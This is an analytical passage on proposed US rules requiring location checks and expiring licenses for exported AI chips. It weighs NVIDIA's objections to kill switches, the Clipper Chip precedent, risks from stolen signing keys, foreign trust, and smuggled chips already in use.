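Shepardson and Freifeld report that the package includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that it takes language from the Chip Security Act. The June deadlines and list of mechanisms may have changed, because negotiators softened another of the three bills, on chipmaking equipment, before including it. The package would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and have Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

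Those are legal licenses that a company needs before it may sell or rent out computing power, not signed messages that a chip checks before it runs.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA published its objections in August 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argues that a built-in control would create a single point of failure, help hackers, and damage trust in American technology. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It accepts features such as a phone's remote wipe because they are optional and the user controls them.

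NVIDIA has commercial reasons to resist controls on its exports, and its own practice is less absolute than its objection. It sold graphics cards with a limit on cryptocurrency mining that owners could not switch off, and it slows unlicensed virtual GPUs. It can also sign a firmware update that stops a GPU from computing, and the GPU would accept it. NVIDIA therefore already holds much of the power it warns about, but its objection still has merit because owners can now choose not to install such an update, and an expiring license would take that choice away.

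NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, as a historical example. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators could combine the halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. NVIDIA says the scheme created central weaknesses and undermined users' confidence.

The best-known technical flaw in Clipper let users evade government surveillance. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, demonstrated it in 1994. Each call began with a block of data that investigators needed to identify the key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold an encrypted call without giving investigators a usable block. For usage rules, Clipper shows the danger of weak checks on hardware held by hostile owners as much as the danger of government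 power.

The comparison is also imperfect because Clipper's keys gave access to private conversations, while a license key can only permit a chip to run. Someone who stole a license key would learn nothing from it about the owner's work.

### A central authority as a target

Whoever can stop a million chips is an obvious target for spies, criminals and saboteurs. Expiring licenses reduce one part of this danger because they contain no "off" command, so a thief with the license key can keep chips running but can't stop them. Owners can also carry licenses into a building by hand, so governed chips don't need a permanent network connection that attackers could use.

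An attacker who wants to cause harm could instead disable the licensing service for longer than the licenses last, or steal enough signing keys to issue a rule that cripples the chips. Requiring several signers makes the theft harder, and a built-in range for each setting limits what an attacker can do with stolen keys. But Clipper's keys were split between two agencies of the same government. Requiring several signers reassures a foreign owner only if at least one signer is independent of the government the owner fears.

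None of this helps if NVIDIA's firmware key can override the other keys. Compulsory updates would make a stolen firmware key, or an honest mistake by its holder, more dangerous. A cautious data center can now wait a month to see whether a new release causes trouble elsewhere, but it couldn't if its licenses ran out after 18 days. The authority could release updates to a few chips first and extend everyone else's licenses in the meantime, but hostile owners would also get the extra time.

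### Flaws that nobody can repair

NVIDIA calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Advocates of open designs reply that outsiders can check a design for mistakes before manufacturing makes them permanent, and that a small license check is easier to review than a whole GPU.

Publication helps only if someone examines what is published. AMD's use of a published example key went unnoticed for several processor generations, and the attacks that won Raspberry Pi's contest came after the chip was on sale. Making a check replaceable avoids some permanent flaws, but it gives more power to whoever signs the replacement.

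AI chips already contain boot code that nobody can change, so NVIDIA accepts the risk of permanent flaws in principle. But an off-switch that triggers by mistake stops the owner's work, and if the defect is in the circuitry, it might do so on every chip of that model. A chip that wrongly fails a location check only prompts an official to telephone the owner. This difference seems the strongest reason to adopt location checks years before anything that disables chips.

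### Trust abroad

Chinese officials raised the matter before any such mechanism was known to exist. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that NVIDIA could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors and published its statement on kill switches days later. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

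The H20 episode supports both sides. It shows that talk of controls can damage trust by itself, which is NVIDIA's concern, and that promising to have no controls doesn't restore trust, because a foreign buyer can't confirm that billions of transistors contain no secret switch. With a documented mechanism and published rules, buyers would at least know what they were accepting. NVIDIA's argument that there is no "good" secret backdoor doesn't apply to a mechanism that is public and written into the sales contract.

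But a published design doesn't prove that the chip a buyer receives matches it. Buyers would have to take apart a sample, and even then they could miss a well-hidden change. Their main worry is that Washington could stop the chip, and publishing the rules won't reassure them if the rules plainly allow that. A Chinese, Indian or Saudi data center operator might then prefer a weaker chip that its supplier can't disable, and the rules would govern fewer chips. The June bill reflects this concern, since it would require the Commerce Department to compare American chips with foreign competitors every year.

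Shared control might persuade governments that sign a treaty and hold one of the keys to accept the mechanism. It offers nothing to a country targeted by the export controls, and Beijing is unlikely to welcome a mechanism meant to keep chips out of China, however it is designed.

### Powers that grow

A mechanism built to catch smugglers could later be used for other purposes, such as pressuring an ally in a trade dispute or monitoring what companies compute. The Chip Security Act offers some evidence for this fear. It begins with finding diverted chips, but the later assessments in the June version would also cover methods for "the prevention of unauthorized use", a step toward controlling what a chip does as well as knowing where it is.

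But the bill's history also shows that political resistance can shrink such powers, at least while they are new and the affected companies are rich. Over 13 months of lobbying and negotiation, the bill's deadlines grew longer and its duties became optional.

Designers can limit the signers' power by building chips that accept only changes within a fixed range, require every rule to be published before it takes effect, and keep a baseline of permitted uses that no update can remove. These limits bind the signers on chips that already have them, but a legislature can demand wider powers in the next generation, and a government that can give orders to the manufacturer may be able to get around the limits in firmware. An owner who reads an abusive rule in advance still has to accept it or lose every use of the chip that the baseline doesn't protect.

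### Chips already sold

Safeguards in future hardware do not affect chips already in use. The people who hold the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips have no license to renew. NVIDIA could write firmware that adds a license check to some existing models, but these holders would not install it. They would not install a location check either, and under the June bill that check would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer after the rule takes effect.

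Honest buyers of new chips would depend on a distant authority and face the risk of a faulty check from the first day. Smugglers and hostile governments could keep using older chips for several years, until the new ones replaced them. Old chips might even rise in price because they lack the controls.
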